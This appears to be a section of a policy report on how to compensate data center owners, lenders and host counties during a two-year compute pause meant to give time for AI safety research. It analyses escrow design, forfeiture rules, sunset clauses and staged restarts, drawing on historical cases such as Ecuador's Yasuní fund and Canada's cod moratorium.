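Climate policy has the same problem. Hagen, Jaakkola and Vogt (*IAEE Energy Forum*, 2019) explain that its costs come at once, while the gains that could pay for compensation come later. By then, new politicians with no interest in paying may be in power. Interest groups expect this and resist the policy, even when it would produce enough to compensate everyone. Edenhofer (2024), in *Does fairness matter for the political efficacy of compensation*, also warns that a change of government can make compensation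 less credible, especially when budgets are tight.

Compensation is more expensive when owners doubt they will be paid. If they see only a 50 percent chance of payment, a promise of \$8.8 billion is worth \$4.4 billion to them, and the government must promise twice as much to get the same effect. Escrow removes most of this doubt. The government gives the money to a third party before the pause begins, and the third party pays the owners if they meet the conditions. A later government that wanted to avoid paying would have to intervene to stop the payment instead of simply failing to make it.

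Setting the money aside in a budget is not enough, because lawmakers can take it back later. The U.S. Congress used to approve funds for public broadcasting two years ahead, to protect broadcasters from political pressure. In July 2025 it took back about \$1.1 billion that it had already approved.

### Who pays, who holds the money and who receives it

Escrow has worked between governments that deeply distrusted each other. In January 1981, the United States moved about \$8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England, controlled by Algeria's central bank. Algeria released the money once 52 American hostages had left Iran. Most of it went to repay or secure Iran's debts to banks, and less than \$3 billion went to Iran itself. But an escrow for a compute pause would have to withstand two years of political pressure, while the 1981 escrow had to last only hours and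 anyone could see whether the hostages had left.

The escrow would need a simple condition for releasing the money. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy any condition for relaxing limits on AI, whatever the condition's purpose. Other groups might try to keep the limits after they stop being useful. Finke also notes that conditions that are easy to verify tend to be worse measures of whether AI has become safe. An escrow can avoid this problem because its condition doesn't have to measure safety. It can pay out if the site's chips stayed off until month 24, which inspectors can check with power meters and site visits.

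The money could come from taxpayers, from other countries that benefit from the pause, or from the AI industry through a levy on chips. Recipients need it at different times. The table uses the example site and the county tax rules described earlier.

| Recipient | What the pause costs them | When to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | \$160 million of interest a month | Monthly, so that they have no default to act on |
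| Owner, for upkeep | \$50 million a month | Monthly |
| Owner, for lost income | Most of the remaining loss | At the end, if the site stayed off |
| Host county | \$125 million in the second year and \$218 million in the year after | When the county would have collected the tax |
| Workers | Wages, if the owner lets them go | Monthly, whether or not the pause lasts |

The county loses \$343 million, which is small next to the billions that owners and lenders lose. Replacing that money would be a cheap way to satisfy officials who might otherwise persuade a senator to fight for a restart. Paying workers would probably cost even less, since sites employ few people and BP's fund for idled rig workers drew fewer applicants than its organizers expected.

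When Germany decided to stop burning coal for electricity, it gave much more to coal regions than to plant owners. A government commission recommended up to €40 billion for the regions, according to IAEE Energy Forum, and a 2020 law set aside €4.35 billion for the operators of plants burning lignite, or brown coal. Hagen and colleagues attribute the willingness to pay partly to the political attention that struggling eastern regions receive. Data center counties such as Loudoun are often wealthy, so they may get less sympathy.

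### How large the final payment must be

A restart is worth \$0.70 billion a month to the example site's owner. If a debt standstill defers the principal and the escrow pays \$0.21 billion a month to cover interest and upkeep, the owner can get through the pause without defaulting. But it would still gain \$0.49 billion a month by restarting, after losing the escrow payment.

A final payment, which the owner forfeits if the site restarts early, can outweigh this gain. After $t$ months of a 24-month pause, the payment $B$, in billions of dollars, must satisfy

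$$B > 0.49 \times (24 - t).$$

| Month from which the owner prefers to wait | Final payment must exceed | Total cost, with monthly payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$11.8 billion | \$16.8 billion |
| 6 | \$8.8 billion | \$13.9 billion |
| 12 | \$5.9 billion | \$10.9 billion |
| 18 | \$2.9 billion | \$8.0 billion |

(These sums ignore interest, which the money in escrow could earn and add to the final payment.)

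Monthly payments keep the owner solvent but give it little reason to wait. By month 18 the owner has received \$3.8 billion, which it keeps even if it restarts early. Monthly payments alone would have to be the full \$0.70 billion, or \$16.8 billion in total, to remove the gain from restarting. Money held back until the end is more efficient because the owner could still lose all of it in month 18.

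The final payment does least to discourage lobbying at the start, when the owner has the most income to gain from a restart. But the government's resolve should also be strongest then. The government could rely on binding rules in the early months and make the final payment large enough to outweigh the owner's gain from a restart by the time it expects its resolve to weaken. In the running example, impatient ministers want to end the pause at month 12, so a final payment of just over \$5.9 billion would be enough from then on. The owner would still lobby before that, but at month 6 it would gain only \$2.9 billion from a restart, compared with \$12.6 billion without compensation.

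The required payment depends heavily on what the site earns. If a gigawatt brings in nearly \$2 billion a month, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate, a final payment that works from month 6 would have to be around \$30 billion. Owners will have a strong incentive to overstate their earnings. A government could limit this by using audited accounts from before anyone proposed the pause.

### If the owner did nothing to end the pause

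Forfeiture seems reasonable when an owner breaks the rules by switching on its chips. It is harder to justify when a new government lifts the order, because even owners that supported the pause lose their payment. If the final payment is \$8.8 billion and the pause ends at month 18, an owner gains \$2.9 billion from restarting early but forfeits the payment, which leaves it \$5.9 billion worse off than if the pause had lasted its full term.

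This harshness gives owners a strong reason to defend the pause, but they would defend it just as strongly against an early end that the plan allowed. If researchers found a reliable way to control AI in month 18, ending the pause then would cost the owner \$5.9 billion.

A fairer rule would make the owner forfeit only what it gains from the restart, \$0.49 billion for each remaining month. If the restart came at month 18, the owner would lose \$2.9 billion and keep \$5.9 billion. The escrow would cost no more if the pause lasted. From month 6 onward the owner would gain nothing from ending the pause early, but it would no longer have a financial reason to support it.

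Paying in proportion to the months served doesn't work as well. If the pause ended at month 18, the owner would keep three quarters of the \$8.8 billion and forfeit only \$2.2 billion, leaving it about \$0.7 billion ahead.

Another option is to pay any owner whose chips stay off until month 24, even if the government lifts the order before then. Owners who had planned on the payment could still earn it, so few machines might come back on if the government ended the pause early. But the payment would need to be larger, because the first sites to restart could charge high prices while most computing power was still off. Voters might also resent paying for idle chips after their government had decided it wanted them running.

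The escrow contract must also specify who gets forfeited money. If the money returns to the treasury, the government could collect \$8.8 billion from the example site alone by ending the pause at month 6. *Climate Policies, Investments, and the Role of Elections* (Hagen and Kollenbach, 2025) describes how a government can use subsidies for green investment to limit what its successor does. Money in escrow could limit a successor similarly, but only if the successor can't recover it. Sending it to a rival country would make an early restart especially unattractive, but would also give the rival a reason to provoke one. A research or disaster relief fund with no say over the pause would be a safer recipient.

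### Stranded assets and the pull toward extremes

An idle data center is a stranded asset, an investment that unexpectedly loses value, often because of a new law. Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer (2020), in *All or nothing*, modeled how governments treat such assets when they set a carbon tax. In their model, a moderate tax that strands assets doesn't last, and the government ends up with either no carbon tax or one so high that nobody invests in fossil fuels.

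This happens because power plants are hard to put to another use once built. A government that announced one tax may then prefer another, either to protect the owners' profits or to collect more revenue from plants that can't be moved. Investors foresee this. If they expect leniency, they build, and the government then has plants to protect. If they expect a prohibitive tax, they build nothing, so there are no plants for the tax to strand. Investors' expectations are correct in both cases, so no assets are stranded.

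A compute pause could be pushed toward the same extremes, since chips bought in the hope of an early restart add to the pressure for one, like the houses on the flood plain. The lenient outcome is more likely for a pause planned today, because companies have already spent enormous sums on data centers.

In the model, which extreme wins depends on the lobbying power of landowners and fossil resource owners. Landowners gain from climate policy because wind farms, solar plants and energy crops need a lot of land, as Edenhofer explains in PIK's *Landowners play a decisive role in the success of climate policy* (2019). A compute pause has no obvious beneficiaries who are equally powerful.

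Compensation could help a limited pause last without being strict enough to stop all investment, because owners who are paid to wait have less reason to demand a reversal. But the payments also protect investors from the loss that would have discouraged them from building.

German investors seem to have counted on such protection before anyone offered it. In March 2015 the government proposed a levy on emissions that would have made many old lignite plants unprofitable. It later offered €1.61 billion to put some of them in reserve instead. *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors' Expectations*, a CESifo paper by Sen and von Schickfus, found that the share prices of the plants' owners, RWE and E.ON, did not react to either proposal. They fell only when it emerged that European Union rules might forbid the compensation. The two companies then lost more than 20 percent of their value,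 according to IAEE Energy Forum.

Such expectations can be self-fulfilling. If investors are sure of being paid, refusing to pay them may cause a crash that a government can't tolerate. Sen and von Schickfus therefore advise governments to commit in advance to a policy path, to any compensation, or to both.

### Building more in order to be paid

Huleux (2024), in *Why is there still investment in polluting capital?*, found that investors who expect both a carbon tax and a large enough bailout build more polluting capital than they would if no climate policy were coming. A short-sighted government may promise a bailout because the extra investment raises output for a while. Committing never to bail anyone out lowers output today but makes the later transition cheaper.

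The prospect of compensation could lead investors to build a site they would otherwise reject. Suppose a site more profitable than the example site costs \$40 billion and would be worth \$44 billion without a pause but only \$27 billion with one. If the chance of a pause is 50%, the site is worth about \$36 billion on average, less than it costs, so investors don't build it. If they expect \$13.9 billion in compensation during a pause, the average rises to about \$42 billion and they build it, leaving the government with another site to compensate if a pause happens.

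The usual remedy is for the escrow to cover only chips that were running before a cutoff date. That date would have to fall before the first serious talk of a pause, so that nobody could rush to qualify. Later buyers would buy at their own risk, but they would still ask for help once their chips were idle, and a government that feared a crash might agree. A fixed list of sites and a fixed sum would make such help harder to grant, because adding anyone to the list would take new money.

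A levy on new chips would discourage overbuilding and help fill the escrow. Steckel argues in PIK's article that a tax on carbon-intensive investments would be less exposed to policy reversals than a tax on emissions. The government collects an investment tax when companies build, before they have sunk their money. A levy of about 36 percent on the example site's \$30 billion of equipment would have covered the \$10.9 billion needed for a final payment that works from month 12. Owners have not paid such a levy on chips already installed, so the first pause would need money from somewhere else.

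### Ecuador's attempt to sell a promise

In 2007, Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon. In return, he wanted the rest of the world to pay half the income Ecuador would give up. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador* (2013) describes a target of \$3.6 billion over 13 years. The United Nations Development Programme held the money, and contributors who gave at least \$50,000 received certificates they could redeem if Ecuador ever drilled.

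The committee that governed the fund was less independent. Ecuador's government held three of its six full seats, and its chair had the deciding vote. So the government, the fund's main beneficiary, also had the most say in how the money was used. The equivalent in a compute pause would be data center owners running the escrow.

Ecuador had said it might abandon the plan unless it raised \$100 million by the end of 2011. It announced that it had raised \$116 million, but about \$47 million of that was German aid that would never go through the fund. UNDP's *2012 Annual Report of the Ecuador Yasuní ITT Trust Fund* (2013) records that a year later the fund had received only \$6.5 million. By August 2013, contributors had committed \$52.2 million but deposited only \$10.2 million. Italy accounted for most of the difference, having paid \$3.9 million of the \$44 million it promised.

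Correa gave up that month. He put the total at \$13.3 million, including money in a second, national trust, or 0.37 percent of the target, according to *Ecuador dumps Amazon nature for oil scheme* (2013). WGBH's *Ecuador to world pay up to save the rainforest* (2013) reports that he described the choice as protecting the whole park, or protecting 99 percent of it and having \$18 billion to fight poverty.

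Correa blamed the rest of the world for the plan's failure, while a German ministry spokesman quoted by Ecuador Times blamed only Correa. Donors had reason to hesitate, because Ecuador was expanding oil drilling elsewhere in the Amazon and its request could sound like blackmail. A German official also feared that paying would set a costly precedent. A government that pays to keep one set of data centers idle could face similar demands from every other industry it wants to restrain.

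The escrow did protect the donors. UNDP's *Ecuador Yasuni Capital Window* shows that by the end of 2014 the agency had returned \$8.6 million of the \$10.6 million it had received, and none of the money had gone to projects. But the prospect of losing about \$10 million was not enough to restrain a government that expected \$18 billion from drilling. The fund never came close to its target, so we can't tell from this case whether a full one would have kept the oil in the ground. Because relying on pledges proved so risky, a government should begin a compute pause only once the money is in the account.

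Ecuador started pumping the oil in 2016. In a referendum in August 2023, 59 percent of those who voted yes or no chose to stop, and the state had a year to withdraw. But by the time of the vote, Ecuador had wells to close and income to replace. When the year was up, most of the wells were still producing.

### Whether the public should pay

A country with fifty sites like the example would need about \$690 billion for payments that work from month 6, close to the \$700 billion Congress authorized for the 2008 bank rescue. A training ban that lets companies keep serving customers with existing models would be much cheaper. The example site's owner would need about \$5.4 billion (\$1.5 billion in monthly payments and a final payment of \$3.9 billion), compared with \$13.9 billion for a full shutdown.

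Competition can also lower the compensation owners accept. Germany held auctions in which the owners of hard coal plants bid for payments to close. In the first, in 2020, owners accepted an average of about €66,000 per megawatt, below the ceiling of €165,000. Owners had to compete because the government didn't need every plant to close at once. Under a soft pause every large site has to stop, so owners would have nobody to compete with.

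Some people would object even if compensation were cheap, because it would reward companies for creating the danger. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* urges the U.S. government to make clear that it will not tolerate a bailout of the industry. Critics could easily call public money for idle chips a bailout. A government could answer that the monthly payments cover only interest and upkeep, and that owners earn the rest by keeping their chips off.

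The government could also pay owners less than they lose, on the grounds that investors knew AI was risky. But owners would then take longer to start preferring the pause to a restart. If the government cut the example site's final payment from \$8.8 billion to \$2.9 billion, the owner would prefer a restart until month 18 rather than month 6. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the other safeguards can hold until then.

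American courts might not require any compensation. In 1942 the U.S. government ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that miners would move to war work, and it lifted the order in 1945. The owners sued, but the Supreme Court decided in 1958 that the government owed them nothing. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* explains that a temporary ban on using land can require compensation, but courts decide this case by case. K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) suggests that claims like the one in the Hill County lawsuit could become a way to get compensation for data center bans nationwide. That case didn't settle the question, because the developer dropped it in exchange for \$100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

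This uncertainty gives both sides a reason to accept a modest escrow payment, with owners giving up their right to sue in return. A court award could not replace the escrow payment, because it might arrive years later and would compensate owners even if they had spent the whole pause lobbying to end it.

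## Setting the end date, the reviews and the terms of extension

A final payment in month 24 keeps owners patient only if they believe the pause will end then. A government can set a date on which the pause ends unless the legislature extends it (an automatic sunset). It can instead end the pause when a condition is met, such as a working method of controlling AI, or leave the order open-ended and decide later. Nobody has tried any of these options on data centers, so the evidence comes from research on temporary laws, two earlier bans and an economic model.

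### What people expect from each kind of ending

| How the pause ends | Owners | Lenders | Rival countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a set date, unless extended | Prepare for the date and fight any extension | Price a known loss | See little point in a late breakout |
| When a condition comes true | Press the judges to declare it met | Have to guess how fast research will go | Distrust whoever judges it |
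| When the government decides | Lobby continuously | Charge for the worst case or bet on politics | Keep a breakout ready in case the pause drags on |

An end date lets lenders estimate their expected loss from an extension. A one-year extension would cost the example site's lenders about \$7 billion, so if they see a 10 percent chance of one, their expected loss is \$0.7 billion. Under an open-ended order, they don't know what length of pause to use in the estimate.

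A date also shortens the time in which cheating pays. An open-ended pause offers no such protection, even as the response window shrinks.

If the pause ends when a condition is met, a country that leads in safety research could decide when that happens by publishing or withholding its results. A loosely worded condition is also a risk, as Texas showed when it lifted half of its halt before publishing any findings from its audit.

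### Why an end date might help

Temporary laws are common. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Gersen traces them from English bankruptcy law to the USA PATRIOT Act. He argues that a temporary law is almost certainly easier to pass than a permanent one, and that opponents have less reason to attack it midway. Few people will lobby to repeal a three-year law in its second year when it is easier to block its renewal in the third.

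At the example site, an immediate restart is worth \$12.6 billion to the owner at month 6 but only \$4.2 billion at month 18, before any compensation. Defeating a one-year extension is worth \$8.4 billion, so after month 12 the owner gains more by fighting an extension than by fighting the pause. But the end date does little to reduce the owner's opposition in the first months, and some temporary laws are repealed before they expire. Congress passed a five-year bankruptcy law in 1800 and repealed it after three years.

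Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognized risks especially well. Lawmakers act before they know much, perhaps while the public is frightened, and must decide again with better information when the law expires. He warns that a temporary law is a poor way to learn how companies would behave under a permanent one, because they may simply wait for it to expire. It works better when the new information comes from outside, such as from scientific research, as it would in a compute pause meant to give safety researchers time.

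People will only believe an end date if renewing the pause is difficult. Britain, for example, brought back its income tax in 1842 for three years, and Parliament still renews it every year.

### Why it might not

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that laws should normally have no end date, partly because every renewal gives lobbyists and politicians something to sell. She quotes a lobbyist who said that temporary tax breaks guarantee "someone who will help pay the mortgage," and a member of Congress who feared losing friends if the breaks became permanent.

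American tax breaks also show that renewal can become a habit. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions that Expired in 2014 (“Tax Extenders”)* reports that 52 temporary provisions lapsed at the end of 2014 and that Congress extended them all. According to the Tax Policy Center's *What are tax extenders*, Congress temporarily renewed the research credit 16 times after 1981 before making it permanent in 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Expired and Expiring Temporary Tax Provisions (Including “Tax Extenders”)* reports that another 40 provisions expired in 2021 and that Congress later extended the energy ones.

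These numbers probably overstate how often a government would extend a compute pause. Companies lobby to renew tax breaks that benefit them, whereas AI companies would lobby to let a pause expire. The 1994 American ban on certain assault weapons is a closer comparison because it burdened a well-organized group. Congress passed it for ten years and let it lapse in 2004, an election year, after lobbying by the National Rifle Association. Gersen looks at many kinds of law and finds that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm.

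Congress renewed the 2014 tax breaks almost a year late and applied them retroactively. A retroactive renewal would not work for a compute pause, because a model trained during the gap would already exist.

Kysar also doubts that people usually overreact to new risks. People dislike certain losses more than uncertain ones and give too much weight to losses that come soon. A pause has immediate, certain costs and later, uncertain benefits, so the public may want to end it too early. In that case, a sunset would help those who want to end the pause too early.

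The right length for a pause is also hard to choose in advance. When the end date arrives, safety researchers may be only halfway through their work, and companies may have spent months preparing to race as soon as the pause ends. Kysar adds that end dates disrupt planning. General Electric, for example, warned investors that a tax provision that had already come up for expiry four times might finally lapse.

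Kysar objects less to temporary laws when they address emergencies or run experiments. Lawmakers can tie an emergency law's end to the event that prompted it, and the coalition behind the law tends to dissolve after that event. A compute pause has features of both an emergency law and an experiment, though the danger that prompted it may remain after two years.

### Canada's cod and America's viruses

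On July 2, 1992, Canada's fisheries minister, John Crosbie, announced a two-year moratorium on commercial fishing for northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador to let the collapsed stock recover. About 30,000 people lost their work.

The cod did not come back. In 1994 the government extended the ban indefinitely and began a C\$1.9 billion program of income support and retraining. The money ran out nine months early because far more people qualified than officials had expected. A small commercial fishery opened in 1999 and closed again in 2003 when the stock weakened.

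Canada lifted the moratorium in June 2024, after almost 32 years. Scientists had recently revised their method and lowered the threshold below which they consider the stock critical, but officials in the fisheries department had still advised against lifting the ban. The new catch limit of 18,000 tonnes was only about 5,000 tonnes more than the government had allowed the year before under a small exception to the ban.

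The two years had been a forecast of when the fish would recover. When it proved wrong, the government dropped the date and made reopening depend on the recovery itself. This was very costly for workers and towns, who had planned for a short interruption. An AI company that remembered this case would be right to ask whether "24 months" was a promise or a forecast.

The cod ban's long life doesn't show that a compute pause would last as long. Fishing crews had little to gain from breaking the ban because there were few fish to catch, whereas idle chips would work as soon as somebody switched them on.

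The U.S. government said from the start that its pause on gain-of-function research would last until it had adopted a policy for such research. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. An outside firm studied the risks and benefits, and an expert board made its recommendations in May 2016. On December 19, 2017, the health department adopted a review framework, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lifted the pause the same day.

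The pause therefore lasted 38 months and ended as announced. It originally affected 21 projects, but NIH exempted 10 of them. It covered only federal money and a handful of laboratories, so there was much less pressure to end it than there would be to end a pause on data centers.

Meeting the condition did not settle whether the research was safe. By early 2023 the department had reviewed only three projects under the framework, and government auditors found the framework's criteria too vague. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause in funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a stricter policy was ready. He gave officials 120 days to write it, and they missed the deadline.

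Canada's condition depended on nature, while American officials could meet theirs by finishing a document. A compute pause could use either kind of condition. A pause that lasts "until researchers can control advanced AI" might keep the machines off for decades. If it lasts "until the government adopts a safety policy", the government might quickly adopt a weak one.

### Fixing the date or fixing the risk

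*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models two promises a government could make. One is to limit delay, so that AI development falls no more than a year behind its normal schedule. The other is to limit risk, so that the chance of a catastrophe in any month stays below a set level. Whether the government can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

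In Gan's example, the final AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if there were no safety research. Researchers must therefore halve the danger almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, and research as productive as Gan's central guess, that takes 17.2 months. Development normally takes 18 months, and the promise allows 12 more, which makes 30. If research is only $a$ times as productive as the guess, both promises can hold only if

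$$\frac{17.2}{a} \le 30, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a \ge 0.57.$$

This is a minimum, because some computing power must also go to development. Gan constructs a plan that works from 0.69 upward, in which the first year is spent entirely on safety research and AI is then developed at the original pace. Gan doesn't establish whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

A government that promises only the length of a pause or only a limit on risk leaves the other uncertain. Gan sets the risk ceiling so that keeping to it means a delay of exactly 12 months at the central guess. The delay grows to 25 months if research is half as productive, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. If the government fixes the length instead, the risk varies. A one-year pause near the start, with the freed computers doing safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 20 percent at the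 central guess. If safety research achieves nothing, a one-year pause at the start leaves the chance at about 70 percent.

These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments and Gan's assumptions, and they describe one stage of AI development. But the comparison favors ending a compute pause on a set date. Lenders and rivals can plan for 24 months, whereas a risk ceiling could extend the pause to 52 without anyone breaking the rules. An inspector can also check whether a date has passed without relying on expert opinion, which would be needed to judge the monthly risk of catastrophe.

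The ceiling may also protect less than it seems to. In Gan's example it is about 5 percent a month, and a project that ran at that level for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A government that wants to limit risk should cap the total risk over the whole period.

Estimates of risk are still useful for deciding whether to extend a pause. In a simplified version of Gan's model, another month of delay makes people safer if

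$$mA > w,$$

where $m$ is the proportion by which a month's research reduces later danger, $A$ is the danger still ahead, and $w$ is the danger of keeping today's models running for that month. With research at its usual pace, delay helps until month 15.9 of development. After that, the existing models are so dangerous that waiting with them in use does more harm than good. A soft pause would switch most of them off and make $w$ very small, but it would also take away computers that safety researchers need, which reduces $m$.

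### A schedule for 24 months

The schedule below sets a firm end date and conditions for changing it. It borrows from the sunset reviews that many American states use for their agencies. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes how a commission in Texas holds hearings and recommends keeping, reforming or abolishing an agency. The agency then closes automatically unless lawmakers act to keep it. Many states also allow or require a preliminary review before the final one, according to Baugus and Bose's *Sunset Legislation in the States* (2015).

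| Month | What happens | Who decides | What evidence counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | The law sets the end date, the tests and the grounds for any change | Legislature | A published forecast of costs and research progress |
| 6 | First report, with no vote | Independent panel | Costs against the forecast, owners' cash reserves, progress on inspections |
| 12 | Preliminary review with public hearings, and no vote | Independent panel | Results of the safety tests named in the law |
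| 18 | Final review and recommendation | Independent panel | When the research will finish at its measured speed |
| 21 | Last day to approve an extension | Legislature | The panel's recommendation, the chip count and money for compensation |
| 24 | Existing models return to service | Nobody, since the law sets the date | Inspectors check only that each site is running permitted models |
| 25 | Training resumes at a limited pace | Nobody | Inspectors check how much computing power goes to training |
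| 30 | The limit on training ends | Nobody | None |

#### Reviews without votes

The legislature doesn't vote at month 12, because the impatient ministers in the running example want to end the pause then. If the pause needed renewal every six months, they could simply let it lapse. Under this schedule, unless the legislature acts, the chips stay off until month 24 and are turned back on afterward.

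The pause can still end early if independent testers confirm a result that the law listed in advance, or if ministers use an escape clause and accept its penalty.

The panel should exclude people who own AI shares or whose research grants depend on a longer pause. It should also publish its data, because owners will otherwise suspect that it has already made up its mind. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports that state sunsets work best when lawmakers might really let something expire and must actively choose to renew it; otherwise, the dates become symbolic.

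#### When to extend

Suppose the law requires researchers to cut the rate of dangerous failures on a set of secret tests to one sixteenth of its starting level. That takes four halvings, and the plan allows six months for each, so the panel should see three halvings by month 18.

If there have been two and a half halvings, each has taken 7.2 months and the work should finish around month 29, so a short extension makes sense. If there have been only one and a half, the work will take until month 48, and a few more months of pause won't be enough to finish it. Extending the pause anyway would put the country on Canada's path. The legislature could instead consider a new law, such as a training ban that lets owners earn money from existing models.

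The pause can be extended twice, by three months each time, so it ends by month 30. The first extension needs a simple majority and the second needs 60 percent. Each extension also delays the later dates in the table by three months. The rising threshold resembles a proposal for emergency powers by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, which Kysar describes. Under Ackerman's plan, the powers lapse after two weeks unless a majority in both houses approves them, and then need renewal every two months by a larger majority each time. Kysar worries that so many votes would take up too much of a legislature's time, but the pause would need at most two extension votes, which should be manageable.

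In the running example, extending the pause to month 30 costs 33 units. The extension is worth that if the whole benefit depends on finishing the work, but not if benefits build up at 5 units a month, since six more months would add only 30 units.

The vote should also depend on three practical matters:

- **Chips.** In Gan's example of two rival countries, the longest safe pause is about 26 months if computing power keeps growing. The legislature should therefore extend the pause only if inspectors confirm that both countries have kept to a freeze on new chips, and if better algorithms haven't made the old chips much more useful.
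- **Money.** Owners should receive their final payment at month 24 whether or not the pause continues, because they have done what the government asked. They then have nothing left to forfeit, so the extension has to cover their full loss. For the example site, that is \$2.1 billion for three months. The debt standstill must continue too.
- **The other country.** If the pause is a joint one, both legislatures must approve the extension. A country that refuses restarts at month 24, and the other may do the same.

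The three months between the vote and the end date give owners time to rehire engineers, test cooling systems and sign up customers. The government should choose a starting date so that month 21 does not fall during an election campaign.

#### Restarting in steps

If every machine could return to full use as soon as the pause ended, companies would spend its last months preparing to train the largest model they could. Allowing existing models to run again before new training resumes reduces the advantage of being ready first and restores most of the machine owners' income.

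The limit on training matters most if computing power has grown while the machines were off. Gan notes the AI Futures Project's warning that unused computing power could lead to very fast progress once an agreement ends. The model also offers a possible way to set the limit, since a country with four times its earlier computing power can repeat the old pace of development with a quarter of the old share.

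The example site used 40 percent of its power for training. If computing power doubled every six months, it would grow sixteenfold in two years, and the limit on training would be 2.5 percent of the site's power. If the chip freeze held, the site could go back to 40 percent. Better algorithms would justify a lower share in both cases. The panel could publish the figure at month 18 so that companies know it before they plan their first training runs.

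Two countries would need to take each step on the same day. Similarly, in Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China raise a ceiling on AI capabilities together and at the same rate. If one country moves to the next step early, the other should be free to follow at once. The training step comes only a month after the first because a country is exposed to a breakout until its own developers are back at work.
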